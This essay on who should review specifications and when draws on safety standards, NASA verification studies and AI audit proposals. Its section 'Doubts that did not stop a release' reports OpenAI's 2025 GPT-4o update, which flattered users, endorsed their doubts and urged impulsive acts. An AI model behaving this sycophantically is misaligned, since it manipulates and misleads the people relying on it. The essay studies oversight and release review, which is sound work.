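When a late stage is compulsory, companies may skip the early ones. The 61508 Association reports that operators quite often plan only stage 3, and then learn of problems too late to avoid wasted work. Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, describes the same habit from consulting on real projects. Keswick estimates that an assessor has about 10 key documents to read at stage 1, 25 at stage 2 and 35 at stage 3, plus drawings and test records. A team that begins at stage 3 has to read all of them at once.

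### Doubts that did not stop a release

Even a good late review achieves nothing if acting on its findings would be too disruptive by then. Red teamers in China told Ren and colleagues that they had seen managers shelve such findings. The details of OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, point to a different problem, although the case looks similar at first.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, not only flattering users but also endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

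OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results, launched, and later called this the wrong decision.

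OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a sound rule. The defect was an omission in a different document, the list of checks a model had to pass before release. That list was in effect a specification for releases.

Two things had changed since OpenAI settled on those checks. First, the update combined several modifications that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Second, OpenAI was seeing much more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A late review is meant to catch changes like these, and the testers seem to have noticed the effect of the first without being able to name it.

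OpenAI could probably have waited, since the previous version was still in service, and its account does not mention a deadline or any harm from a delay. It launched because it had measurements in favor of launching and only an unexplained feeling against it. Commercial pressure may also have contributed. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a business that needs more and more people to use and pay for ChatGPT, and such a business has reason to trust a test in which users like the product. The objection that late findings are too disruptive to act on therefore explains this case less well than it first seems to. The testers' doubts did not stop the release because no rule required OpenAI to give them any weight.

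OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only impressions and the user tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company said it would add tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety checks. The safety report for a later model, *GPT-5.1*, describes tests of mental health and emotional reliance as part of the review before release.

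There is some sign of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better on a sycophancy test than the latest GPT-4o. But better training could have produced that result without the new release rules. The real test of those rules would be whether OpenAI stops a launch because of its testers' doubts even when the numbers look good.

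### Authority and criteria

A late review can affect the release only if someone has the authority to delay the release and the organisation has decided, before anyone knows what the review will find, what would justify a delay. If it decides this months ahead, when the question is still abstract, people have less reason to call a problem minor to protect the launch date.

Keswick's method for stage 3 of IEC 61511 shows one way to do this. The lead assessor sorts unmet requirements into those that should stop the start-up and those that need only a recommendation, but the plant's owner decides whether to start. This arrangement needs outside oversight, and Derbyshire notes that the UK regulator looks for evidence of a stage 3 assessment in its own reviews before start-up. After the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501, the heads of the European Space Agency and the French space agency chose to strengthen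 their existing late review. ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996) announced wider investigative powers for the rocket's qualification review, along with specialised audits.

For the ward agent, the hospital could decide at the outset to stop the launch if the review finds any way to exceed a daily limit without a pharmacist's knowledge, but not if it finds only an unclear sentence that could not lead to harm. It could give the chief pharmacist the power to postpone. It should also leave a few weeks between the review and the launch date, because a launch is hard to postpone at the last minute.

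Criteria fixed in advance can't cover problems nobody has thought of. OpenAI's testers couldn't have pointed to a failed sycophancy test, because there wasn't one. The criteria therefore need a rule for doubts that fit no category. For example, if two experienced testers object but can't say why, the release could wait a week while others look for the cause. Such a rule will sometimes delay a good release. We can't estimate how often from OpenAI's case, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. Keeping the wait short and fixed limits the delay from each false alarm.

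### Early, late or both

A small model helps to compare the options. Let n be the number of defects already in the draft, and m the number that appear later through new clauses or a changed setting. Each review has a detection rate of d. As before, the organisation repairs everything that an early review finds, but only a share ρ of what a late one finds. The numbers of defects left at launch are then:

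- early review only: (1 − d)n + m
- late review only: (1 − ρd)(n + m)
- both: (1 − ρd)[(1 − d)n + m]

A single late review leaves fewer defects than a single early one when ρ is greater than n/(n + m), the share of all defects that were already in the draft. The detection rate d cancels out. If two-thirds of the defects date from the draft, an organisation that acts on more than two-thirds of its late findings would do better with the late review, ignoring the cost of repairs. The table uses invented figures of 10 early defects, 5 later ones and a detection rate of 60 percent.

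| Timing | What it tends to miss | Left of 15 if half of late findings lead to repairs | Left of 15 if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | Later clauses, quirks of the finished system, new users, outdated assumptions | 9 | 9 |
| Late only | Fewer kinds of defect, but deep flaws may go unrepaired | 10.5 | 6 |
| Both | Defects that neither team recognises, and changes after launch | 6.3 | 3.6 |

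The figures for doing both reviews are somewhat optimistic. They are based on the assumption that the late team finds defects the early team missed as easily as any others, but some defects are hard to see. Whether an early or a late review is better on its own depends on ρ. An organisation that knows it tends to ignore late findings has good reason to review early, but it still needs a late review to find the m defects that did not exist at the time of the early one.

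The size of m depends on how much changes. For a railway signal with fixed rules and a fixed location, m may be close to zero. OpenAI, by contrast, released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while the public was finding new uses for it. For a product like that, a review is late only relative to one release. The ward agent would likewise need another review before the hospital moved it to a maternity unit, even if nobody had changed the specification.

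## Who may sit on the review team, and who may not?

The pharmacist who wrote the ward agent's clauses, the programmer who built on them and the manager who promised the launch date would all be poor judges of its specification. A hospital in a hurry would probably ask them to review it anyway, because they know the agent best and need no briefing. Each is unsuitable for a different reason, and each reason also rules out other people.

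### Habit, fear and money

Authors read their intended meaning into what they wrote. If the pharmacist was thinking of the day's total when writing "unusual", clause 3 will seem to be about the day's total at every rereading. Rewarding authors for each defect they find would not help much, because the problem has nothing to do with honesty. It also affects people who wrote nothing. A nurse who heard in the planning meetings what "unusual" was supposed to mean can no longer read the clause as a stranger would.

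Subordinates may see a flaw and keep quiet or understate it. If the specification's author writes a junior pharmacist's appraisal, the pharmacist has good reason to call a dangerous daily limit "worth a second look". Peers can feel similar pressure. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of Space Shuttle software, warns that a checking team inside the developer's own company faces peer pressure that may delay its reports.

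People whose pay depends on delivery want the review to end in approval. The supplier that collects its final payment at launch may be new to the text and have no boss at the hospital to fear, but it still has this incentive. It can act on it without lying, by calling a finding minor or accepting the authors' first explanation. The same is true of a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on the savings from automatic ordering.

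Bringing in a reviewer who is new to the text therefore solves only the problem of habit. If that person reports to the author or earns a bonus at launch, the hospital will have a reviewer who can see the flaw but has a reason not to mention it.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets three requirements that roughly match these problems. Arthur and Nance reproduce the 1998 wording. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and how the system solves it. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, decide what to examine and how and when to do it, and can report their findings without pressure from the developers. Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls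 the review budget, so nobody can end the review early by moving the money elsewhere.

The financial requirement concerns the review's budget, so a hospital that met it would still have to check whether any reviewer's bonus depended on the launch.

Arthur and Nance quote a much older edition of the standard than the current one, IEEE (2025), but the three kinds of independence were still in the 2012 edition at least. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook from the Jabatan Digital Negara, relies on the 2012 edition and says outside checkers should have all three "both in reality and perceptions".

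The National Academies say technically independent reviewers should use their own tools, or at least test the ones they share with the developers, because a shared tool can hide an error from both. If the ward's reviewers relied on the programmer's order simulator, they would also be relying on the programmer's interpretation of "unusual". The Academies also say managerially independent reviewers should give their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time, so the developers can't soften the report before management sees it.

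An organisation can have one kind of independence without the others. When the National Academies examined the Shuttle program, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the program. But the program paid for part of the office's checking, so that work depended on the program continuing to fund it.

NASA also paid two outside companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to check the Shuttle's software. They had not written it, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the companies that had. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only after the program had identified them as pressing. That may have been a sensible use of a limited budget, but a program that decides where its reviewers look can keep them away from a weak spot without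 pressuring them.

The reverse case is a pharmacist who wrote the ward's daily limit, then left to work for a regulator. The pharmacist has a new boss and a new source of income but would still read clause 1 as an author. The National Academies cite the US Navy's Trident submarine program as an example with all three kinds of independence, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it.

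Arthur and Nance think a separate department in the same company is not independent enough, because an internal quality team and the developers eventually report to the same senior manager, who has to worry about schedule and budget as well as quality. They quote the software engineer Robert Lewis, who asked, "Should a meat inspector work for the packing house?" The analogy is fair, but their evidence that office politics overrides technical judgement consists mostly of surveys and remarks by people in the industry. The National Academies give a more specific reason for doubt, which is that an internal team shares the developers' environment and culture and is therefore prone to errors of omission. That is a serious weakness when reviewing a specification. Colleagues who all assume that a pharmacist answers the phone at night are unlikely to notice that the text doesn't cover a night when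 nobody does.

### What nuclear and medical rules require

US nuclear rules are more lenient than Arthur and Nance would like. *Appendix B to Part 50*, still in force in August 2026, sets out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality criteria for nuclear plants. Under Criterion III, the people who check a design must not be those who produced it, but they "may be from the same organization". Criterion I adds that people with quality assurance duties need enough authority and freedom to identify problems, including enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Criterion XVIII bars auditors from auditing areas they are directly responsible for.

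"Other than those who produced it" leaves the designer's boss in an awkward position. In 1976 the regulator addressed this in guidance, the NRC's *Quality Assurance Requirements for the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (1976). Whatever their job title, people should not verify a design if they

- directly supervise the designer,
- specified a single approach to the design,
- ruled out certain design considerations, or
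- established the inputs for the part under review.

A supervisor's check was welcome but did not count as the independent one. Only one of these tests is about rank. The rest are about earlier decisions, so they can exclude people who look independent on an organisation chart. For example, the hospital's finance director might have told the author to use a fixed daily limit and not to consider limits that vary with the number of patients. The director would then fail two of the tests, despite never having managed the author or written any of clause 1.

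The list does not mention the designer's subordinates, so a junior engineer who checked the boss's drawing would pass all four tests. Criterion I, which requires authority and freedom, is the better ground for objecting to that reviewer.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that would match the strictness of quality assurance to each part's importance for safety. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Appendix B would remain for companies that do not choose the alternative, and the NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that the NRC would stop overseeing some suppliers. Companies that chose Appendix T would then rely more on their own checks, so it would matter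 more who carries them out.

For medical devices, the US requirement has probably become weaker. The old Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation required every design review to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the design stage under review. That regulation introduced design controls in 1997, and FDA slides cite an estimate that adequate controls might have prevented 44 percent of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The estimate covers design controls as a whole, so it does not show what the independent reviewer contributed.

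A new regulation took effect on 2 February 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page. It adopts the international standard ISO 13485, which asks for representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists at a design review, but does not explicitly ask for anyone independent. Commentators disagree about whether independent reviewers are still required. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, they are no longer expressly required, though strongly encouraged. MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, argues that the FDA has kept the requirement through supplementary provisions. But the FDA statement it quotes is about the "adequate flexibility" that ISO 13485 gives companies to balance staffing against effective independent review. That sounds more like an expectation than a fixed rule, so the law firm's reading seems more likely to be right.

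The same change lets FDA inspectors read a company's internal audit reports and the records of its management reviews, which the old regulation shielded. Managers may find it harder to ignore their auditors, but the auditors may also write more cautiously because inspectors might read their reports.

### Distance that grows with the danger

Other rules set how independent the reviewer must be according to what could go wrong. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, defines grades of independence. The lowest grades require only that the reviewer is not the person who produced the document. The next grade requires a reviewer who does not report to the same direct superior as that person. The strictest requires a reviewer who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but who can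 still work for the same carmaker.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, adopted in 2022, requires certain financial firms to undergo simulated attacks based on real threats, and it mixes insiders and outsiders over time. A firm may use its own testers if its supervisor approves them and finds that they have enough resources and no conflict of interest, but it must bring in outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers. Even when the testers are internal, an outside provider must supply the information on likely threats. This last rule is useful for specifications too, because it stops insiders from deciding both what the dangers are and whether the firm has dealt with them.

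The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It allows exceptions, such as when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable. But the evaluators test the model, not the document that describes how it should behave.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

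In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme in which outside auditors with access to confidential information verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. They argue that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. In IEEE 1012's terms, an assessor in that position may be technically independent but has little managerial independence.

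Several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose concern money and careers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with companies. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

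Audits are graded on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Independence and access are separate matters, because an auditor with no ties to a company may still depend on it for every fact.

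The scheme would not automatically produce an adversarial review of a model spec, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own policy takes that policy as given. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this by adding regulations and industry best practice as standards, and by letting auditors set their own criteria, but they do not describe an attack on the policy's wording or aims. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the market they propose. This is no reason to reject their arguments, but they would ask an auditor to disclose a similar interest.

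### Candidates for the ward's review

The table applies all this to the ward agent. The verdicts are about who may judge the specification. Anyone may supply information.

| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Exclude | Reads what they meant and has wording to defend |
| Author's manager | Exclude | Probably set the aims or ruled out alternatives, and staff will hesitate to disagree |
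| Implementer | Admit on conditions | Spots ambiguities well before building starts, but afterwards each repair means rework |
| Colleague from another team | Admit on conditions | Needs a different manager, no part in the draft and no bonus tied to the launch |
| Paid contractor | Admit on conditions | The authors must not choose the contractor or influence the fee or the next contract |
| Earlier reviewer | Admit on conditions | Can check old findings, but needs newcomers alongside and must not judge wording they suggested |
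| Affected user | Admit | Knows the work and suffers if it goes wrong, but shouldn't be the only kind of reviewer |
| Competitor | Admit on conditions | Has no wish to please, but needs restricted access and must supply cases that others can rerun |

The implementer is the hardest case to decide. Before writing any code, the programmer who would otherwise settle on 10 vials has good reason to ask what "unusual" means, because a clear text makes the job easier. Six months later, the programmer has less reason to ask, because the answer could mean rewriting the order screen. The hospital could reasonably let the programmer join an early pass but no later ones.

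Appendix B, a nuclear rule, supports using earlier reviewers again. It sends a changed document back to the organisations that reviewed the original, unless the company designates another. Those reviewers remember why they objected to a clause and will notice if a repair fails to address the objection. But they also need newcomers alongside them because, like the critics of an early draft, they grow used to the text.

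Nurses and patients may sit on the review team, although they have a stake in the ward agent, because they stand to lose different things from the purchasing manager, who is excluded. A patient loses if the hospital approves an unsafe specification. Nurses' and patients' evidence still needs some care. In guidance on checking reused software, IEEE (2005) counts interviews with a system's users as independent analysis but warns that their observations can be subjective, biased and error-prone. For example, nurses who are tired of alerts may well prefer a loose definition of "unusual".

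A competitor, such as the software company that lost the contract, would like the specification to fail. That bias does less damage than a bias towards approval, because the hospital can check what the competitor reports. If the competitor claims that eight orders of five vials alert nobody, someone can test it. A false finding wastes an hour, but nobody can check a finding that a friendly reviewer chose to leave out. This argument holds only for findings that come with a concrete case. A rival that wanted to delay a good system could hold it up for weeks with fifty vague complaints.

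An AI model has no appraisal or bonus at stake, but it is not independent of the specification if it helped to draft the text or comes from the company that wrote it.

### The case against outsiders

The most common complaint about outside reviewers is that they don't know enough about the system. Internal teams already know it, so they learn faster and cost less. The National Academies say that even a technically independent team needs members who know the system or have enough related experience to learn it quickly. They also report the US Air Force's experience that the further a checking team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers.

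The ward needs reviewers who are experts in the subject but don't already know what the specification's authors meant. The programmer, the agent and next year's staff will also read the text without having attended the meetings, so they may well misread it in the same way as an outside reviewer. Reviewers still need to know the subject, because someone who knows nothing about opioids will not see the danger in letting the agent order hydromorphone in place of morphine.

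Qualified reviewers are scarce. A small hospital may have two pharmacists who understand automated ordering, and both probably helped to write the clauses. The nuclear rule that lets a checker come from the same organisation makes it possible to staff a review, as does the flexibility in the new device regulation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover missing expertise. Two hospitals could do much the same more cheaply by reviewing each other's specifications. They would have to guard against leniency, since each team knows that the other will review its work.

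Outsiders also cost money. Arthur and Nance cite Lewis's estimate that independent checking from the requirements phase through to deployment adds 10 to 18 percent to development costs, with the lower end for large projects. That buys far more than a review of one document, which should cost much less. (Whether independent reviewers find enough extra defects to justify the expense is a question for measurement.)

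Giving reviewers access is risky, because anyone who learns that the ward's system ignores orders below 10 vials knows how to divert morphine without an alert. An AI company has similar worries about showing outsiders how its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues propose that only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For information too sensitive to share directly, they suggest that auditors might see a summary or analysis produced by AI. That could work for training records or computing budgets, but it would be of little use for a specification, where the defect may be a single undefined word that any decent summary would leave out. Reviewers need the exact text, so it has to be protected by limiting who reads it and where, and by keeping the findings confidential until the authors have fixed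 the defects.

The hardest objection is that a paid outsider may want the next contract. To use invented figures, suppose future work from the client is worth £200,000, and the contractor's chance of getting it is 80 percent after a mild report but 30 percent after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the contractor £100,000 on average, which could easily be several times the fee for the review. A contractor in this position has a stronger motive to approve than many employees do, despite being an outsider.

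Two remedies follow from the formula. The client can stop anyone whom a harsh report would embarrass from deciding on future work, which brings a and b closer together. Or it can rule out repeat contracts, which reduces V to zero, but then it loses what the contractor learned about the system. Neither remedy fully works, because other clients may hear about a harsh report and hire someone gentler, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for the whole industry.

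Arthur and Nance say more simply that an independent checker owes allegiance only to the customer. This works when one organisation buys a system and another builds it, as with a government agency and its contractor. But a hospital that writes the rules for its own agent is both the customer and the author, and so is an AI company that writes a model spec. Patients, or the public, have the strongest interest in a harsh review, but they aren't paying for it. Full financial independence would then require someone else to hold the budget, such as a regulator, an insurer or a fund that many companies pay into. Where none exists, the best substitute is probably a part of the organisation that would suffer from an accident but gains nothing from the launch. In the hospital, that could be the board's patient safety committee.

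### Letting authors answer but not judge

Few organisations can review a specification without any help from its authors. Usually, as a compromise, the authors answer the reviewers' questions but have no say in which findings stand. According to IEEE's guidance on reused software, interviews with developers can give good insight into a design, but they depend on what the developers remember, and the result is "not a totally independent analysis".

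The reviewers should first read the specification alone and write down their interpretations, because they can't disregard an explanation once they have heard it. They then send the authors their questions in writing. Suppose a reviewer asks whether "unusual" refers to a single order or the day's total, and the pharmacist replies that it is obviously the day's total. The pharmacist will consider the matter settled, but the reviewer should record a defect because the specification doesn't say which is meant.

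Before the report is final, the authors can correct errors of fact. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI companies, as long as the companies cannot influence the conclusions. The line between fact and judgement is usually clear. If a reviewer warns about hydromorphone and the ward doesn't stock it or plan to, the authors should say so, and the reviewer should revise the finding. If the authors reply that no sensible agent would split its orders, they are giving an opinion about how much the loophole matters, and the reviewer should keep the finding.

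Some replies fall in between. The authors might say that the supplier's system rejects repeat orders within an hour, which the reviewers cannot see for themselves. The reviewers can ask for a demonstration. If the claim is true, they should still ask whether the specification ought to mention it, since the hospital may one day change suppliers.

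## Do independent reviewers find more?

Authors, their subordinates and people paid on delivery all have reasons to miss or excuse a flaw, but that doesn't prove outsiders find more. Barry Boehm wrote in 1984 that checking produces its "best results" when the checker is independent of the developer and of whoever wrote the specification. Arthur and Nance quote this in support of independent checking, but it is an experienced engineer's opinion, not a measurement. Researchers tried to measure the effect of independence in three studies with NASA connections, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

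### Two groups at Virginia Tech

Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* that independent checking adds significant value. In the study, which NASA's Langley Research Center funded, researchers at Virginia Tech gave two groups the same requirements in autumn 1995 and asked each to design, code and test a program. Only one group had an independent checking team, which followed a modified version of a US Army method.

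According to Arthur and Nance, the group with checkers detected errors a full phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. Its program also did better in a test of correct operation, and its documentation was much better. They credit the better documentation to the checkers, who kept insisting that the developers deal with each anomaly.

These effects are large, but there was only one group in each condition, so a better programmer in the group with checkers could have produced the same results. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* reports that the differences were statistically significant. With two groups, such a test can show that faults took less time to remove in one project than in the other, but not that the checkers were the reason. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the work a "quasi-experiment",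 meaning a comparison without all the controls of a true experiment, and a proof of concept for a more expensive experiment. The team published its findings repeatedly, beginning with *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), so a list of citations can make one comparison look like several.

Accounts of the other group differ. Arthur and Nance write that both groups had some form of checking, but only one had independent checking. The earlier summaries mention a checking team for one group and nothing comparable for the other. Both accounts can be right if the other group tested its own program, as the researchers had asked, but had nobody whose job was to examine the requirements and the design. In that case, the study compared developers alone with developers plus checkers.

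None of the published summaries gives the size of either group or of the checking team. If five developers worked alone and another five had two checkers, for example, the second project had 40 percent more people. Two extra colleagues from the same office, told to read everything and report problems, might have produced some of the same benefit. To isolate the effect of independence, a study would have needed to add two such colleagues to the group without checkers.

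The halved effort is also an average per fault, which can fall even when total work rises. Suppose a group has ten faults that take four hours each to remove. If checkers report another twenty trivial ones that take an hour each, the average falls from four hours to two, while the total work rises from 40 hours to 60. The researchers attribute the drop to earlier detection, which is plausible, but the average alone isn't enough to rule out more reports of trivial faults as the cause.

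### Two projects at Goddard

Page's *Methodology Evaluation* describes the disappointing trial at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which compared two projects that had independent checkers with two similar projects begun about 16 months earlier. Computer Sciences Corporation developed the software for all four, which was for satellite operations on the ground. The checkers worked in a different part of the same company. They examined the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported everything they found but repaired nothing. Their effort was 16 to 18 percent of the developers' effort.

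The laboratory that ran the study set a target for each of seven measures:

| Measure | Target | Result with checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of reported errors | Down by half | Down 84 to 90 percent |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | Down by half | 26 and 23 percent, against 23 and 18 before |
| Errors found after acceptance testing began, as a share of the total | Down by half | 15.6 and 17.5 percent, against 18.2 and 23.0 before |
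| Relative cost of correcting those late errors | Down 20 to 25 percent | No fall |
| Share of cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the 29 percent average | 26.6 and 31.1 percent |
| Errors in operation, per thousand lines of code | Below the average of 0.5 to 0.6 | Both projects above average |
| Developers' staff-months per thousand lines | No more than the average of 1.7 | 2.2 |

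Page scored this as a plus for requirements, a zero for each of the next five measures and a double minus for cost. The laboratory's later paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, reports only that independent checking helped neither the overall process nor the product. That is a fair assessment of the method as a way of building satellite software, but it omits the measure concerning specifications, the only one on which the checkers far exceeded their target.

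The fall in requirements errors is indirect evidence. Nobody formally recorded errors during the design phase, so the laboratory could not count what the checkers caught then and inferred their success from how few requirements errors turned up later. The share of requirements errors could also have fallen because other kinds of error became more common, but that would explain a drop of 84 to 90 percent only if the total number of errors had grown at least sixfold. One of the checked projects had 10.6 errors per thousand lines before acceptance testing, only about a third more than the 7.9 in one of the earlier projects.

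Requirements errors were also at least twice as common in the earlier projects once the software was in use. Those projects had been running longer, although Page notes that nearly all corrections at Goddard came in the first six months. The most likely explanation is that the checkers found many requirements defects that would otherwise have remained, though the checked projects may simply have started with clearer requirements.

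Page calculates that the two checked projects together took about 85 percent more effort per line than the two earlier ones, but the earlier pair seem to have taken unusually little. Adding the checkers' 16 to 18 percent to the developers' 2.2 staff-months gives about 2.6, roughly 50 percent more than the laboratory's average of 1.7. Page also attributes part of the developers' lost productivity to "some other problems" rather than to the checkers.

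### The Space Shuttle's launch-day software

Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, examined software that updated the Space Shuttle's flight data on launch day. Intermetrics, one of the outside companies that checked Shuttle software, had filed 109 reports on it. The researchers set nine aside and counted 695 separate errors reported in the other 100.

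The software had nine components. For five of them, the developers produced the usual sequence of documents, from requirements to detailed design, and the checkers could read each one as it appeared. The checkers made 88 percent of their findings in those five components before coding began. For the other four, some or all of the early documents were missing, and the figure was 25 percent.

Neal and colleagues concluded that independent checking had reduced the project's cost. Their data don't establish this, because they had no record of what any repair cost. They inferred the savings from Boehm's curve and similar studies. They cite a general range of 10 to 15 percent of development cost for the checking itself. They did not rank the errors by severity, and they had no comparable project without checkers. One of the authors worked for Intermetrics.

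The contrast between the two sets of components shows that checkers need documents to read, which is almost true by definition, since nobody can report an error in a requirements document that doesn't exist. The study includes no count of the developers' own findings, so it can't show whether Intermetrics found anything the developers would have missed.

Later estimates of the financial return have the same weakness. A 2008 study, cited in slides from a NASA conference, put the return at between 1.5 and 12 times the cost but found no common method of calculating it. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces a claimed benefit of $1.6 billion to someone multiplying the $19 million NASA spent on independent checking in 2006 by a supposed return of 83 to 1, and argues that the calculation makes no sense. NASA now justifies independent checking more by what a failure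 could cost, and its current guidance directs checkers to its most critical and high-profile projects.

### Why the results diverge

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The Virginia Tech researchers measured how soon developers found faults and how quickly they removed them. The Goddard researchers also measured the errors that remained in operation and the total cost, including the cost of the checkers. A project can find faults sooner and still cost more, so both results could be correct.

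The comparisons also differ in how alike the groups were. Virginia Tech's two groups worked from identical requirements, while Goddard's projects each served a different satellite. But Goddard's developers were professionals working to real launch dates. They lost between 20 and 40 percent of their reserved computer time to breakdowns and delayed launches, and the checkers needed the same machines to run their own tests.

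Relations between the teams may matter as much as the method. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) says checking is most valuable for the constant feedback between checkers and developers, and warns against judging it only by the number of discrepancies found. That feedback went badly at Goddard, where each team became one more adversary for the other and the manager who oversaw both received twice as many complaints. Page calls the trial "a management headache". The laboratory had expected dealings with the checkers to take about 10 percent of the developers' effort, but the developers' costs ran 30 percent above average.

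It was also Goddard's first attempt, and Page admits to many mistakes. The laboratory still expected independent checking to pay for itself on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, or 5 to 6 staff-years for flight software that had to be more reliable. Most of its projects took between 4 and 12 staff-years. That expectation fits Radatz's four large military and aerospace programs, where early checking recovered most or all of its cost.

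The studies agree more about requirements than their conclusions suggest. Goddard's checkers did their best work on requirements, and Arthur and Nance report that Virginia Tech's checkers caught ambiguous and unclear statements before these could cause further errors. A hospital that wants a second opinion on three pages of clauses is buying only a requirements review, without the separate system tests, so it would avoid much of Goddard's expense.

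### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Suppose the hospital hires two review teams of pharmacists from different cities who never speak to each other. Both teams read "Never order more of a drug in one day than the daily limit" and see nothing wrong, because they know what a day's supply means and don't think about the clock. A software engineer would ask when the day ends. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can order 40 vials at 23:55 and another 40 at 00:05.

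An experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson suggests that such coincidences are common. They were testing N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voting program takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same input, and the majority will almost always be right.

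Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had prepared beforehand.

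The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was wrong on fewer than one input in a hundred. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on roughly 130 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. In one shared mistake, programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers when the computer rounds its numbers. The programmers made this mistake independently, and it is an easy one for anyone who has learned trigonometry but has not thought hard about rounding.

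The same reasoning applies to reviewers, and a little algebra shows how much it matters. Let q be the probability that a team misses a particular defect. Some defects are harder to see than others, so q varies. If two teams work separately but have the same training, and therefore the same q for each defect, then the share of defects that both miss is

mean(q²) = (mean q)² + variance(q).

Suppose half the defects in a specification are easy for pharmacists, who miss 10 percent of them, and half are hard, so that they miss 70 percent. One team of pharmacists misses 40 percent overall. Two teams together miss 25 percent, rather than the 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) expected if their misses were independent, because both struggle with the same defects. Suppose instead that the second team is made up of software engineers, who are equally good on average but miss 70 percent of the pharmacists' easy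 defects and 10 percent of their hard ones. The two teams together miss only 7 percent. The difference between 25 and 7 percent comes entirely from the choice of people, though these figures are invented and the opposite strengths are unrealistically neat.

The analogy is limited because Knight and Leveson used students and a single problem, and their programmers wrote code, while reviewers look for faults in someone else's text. Some of the coincident failures might also have come from the specification that all the programmers read, but this matters little for a review, because both teams will read the same specification too. The experiment also doesn't show that a second team with the same training is useless. In the example, such a team still reduces the missed defects from 40 percent to 25 percent.

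### The adviser who did not read the reports

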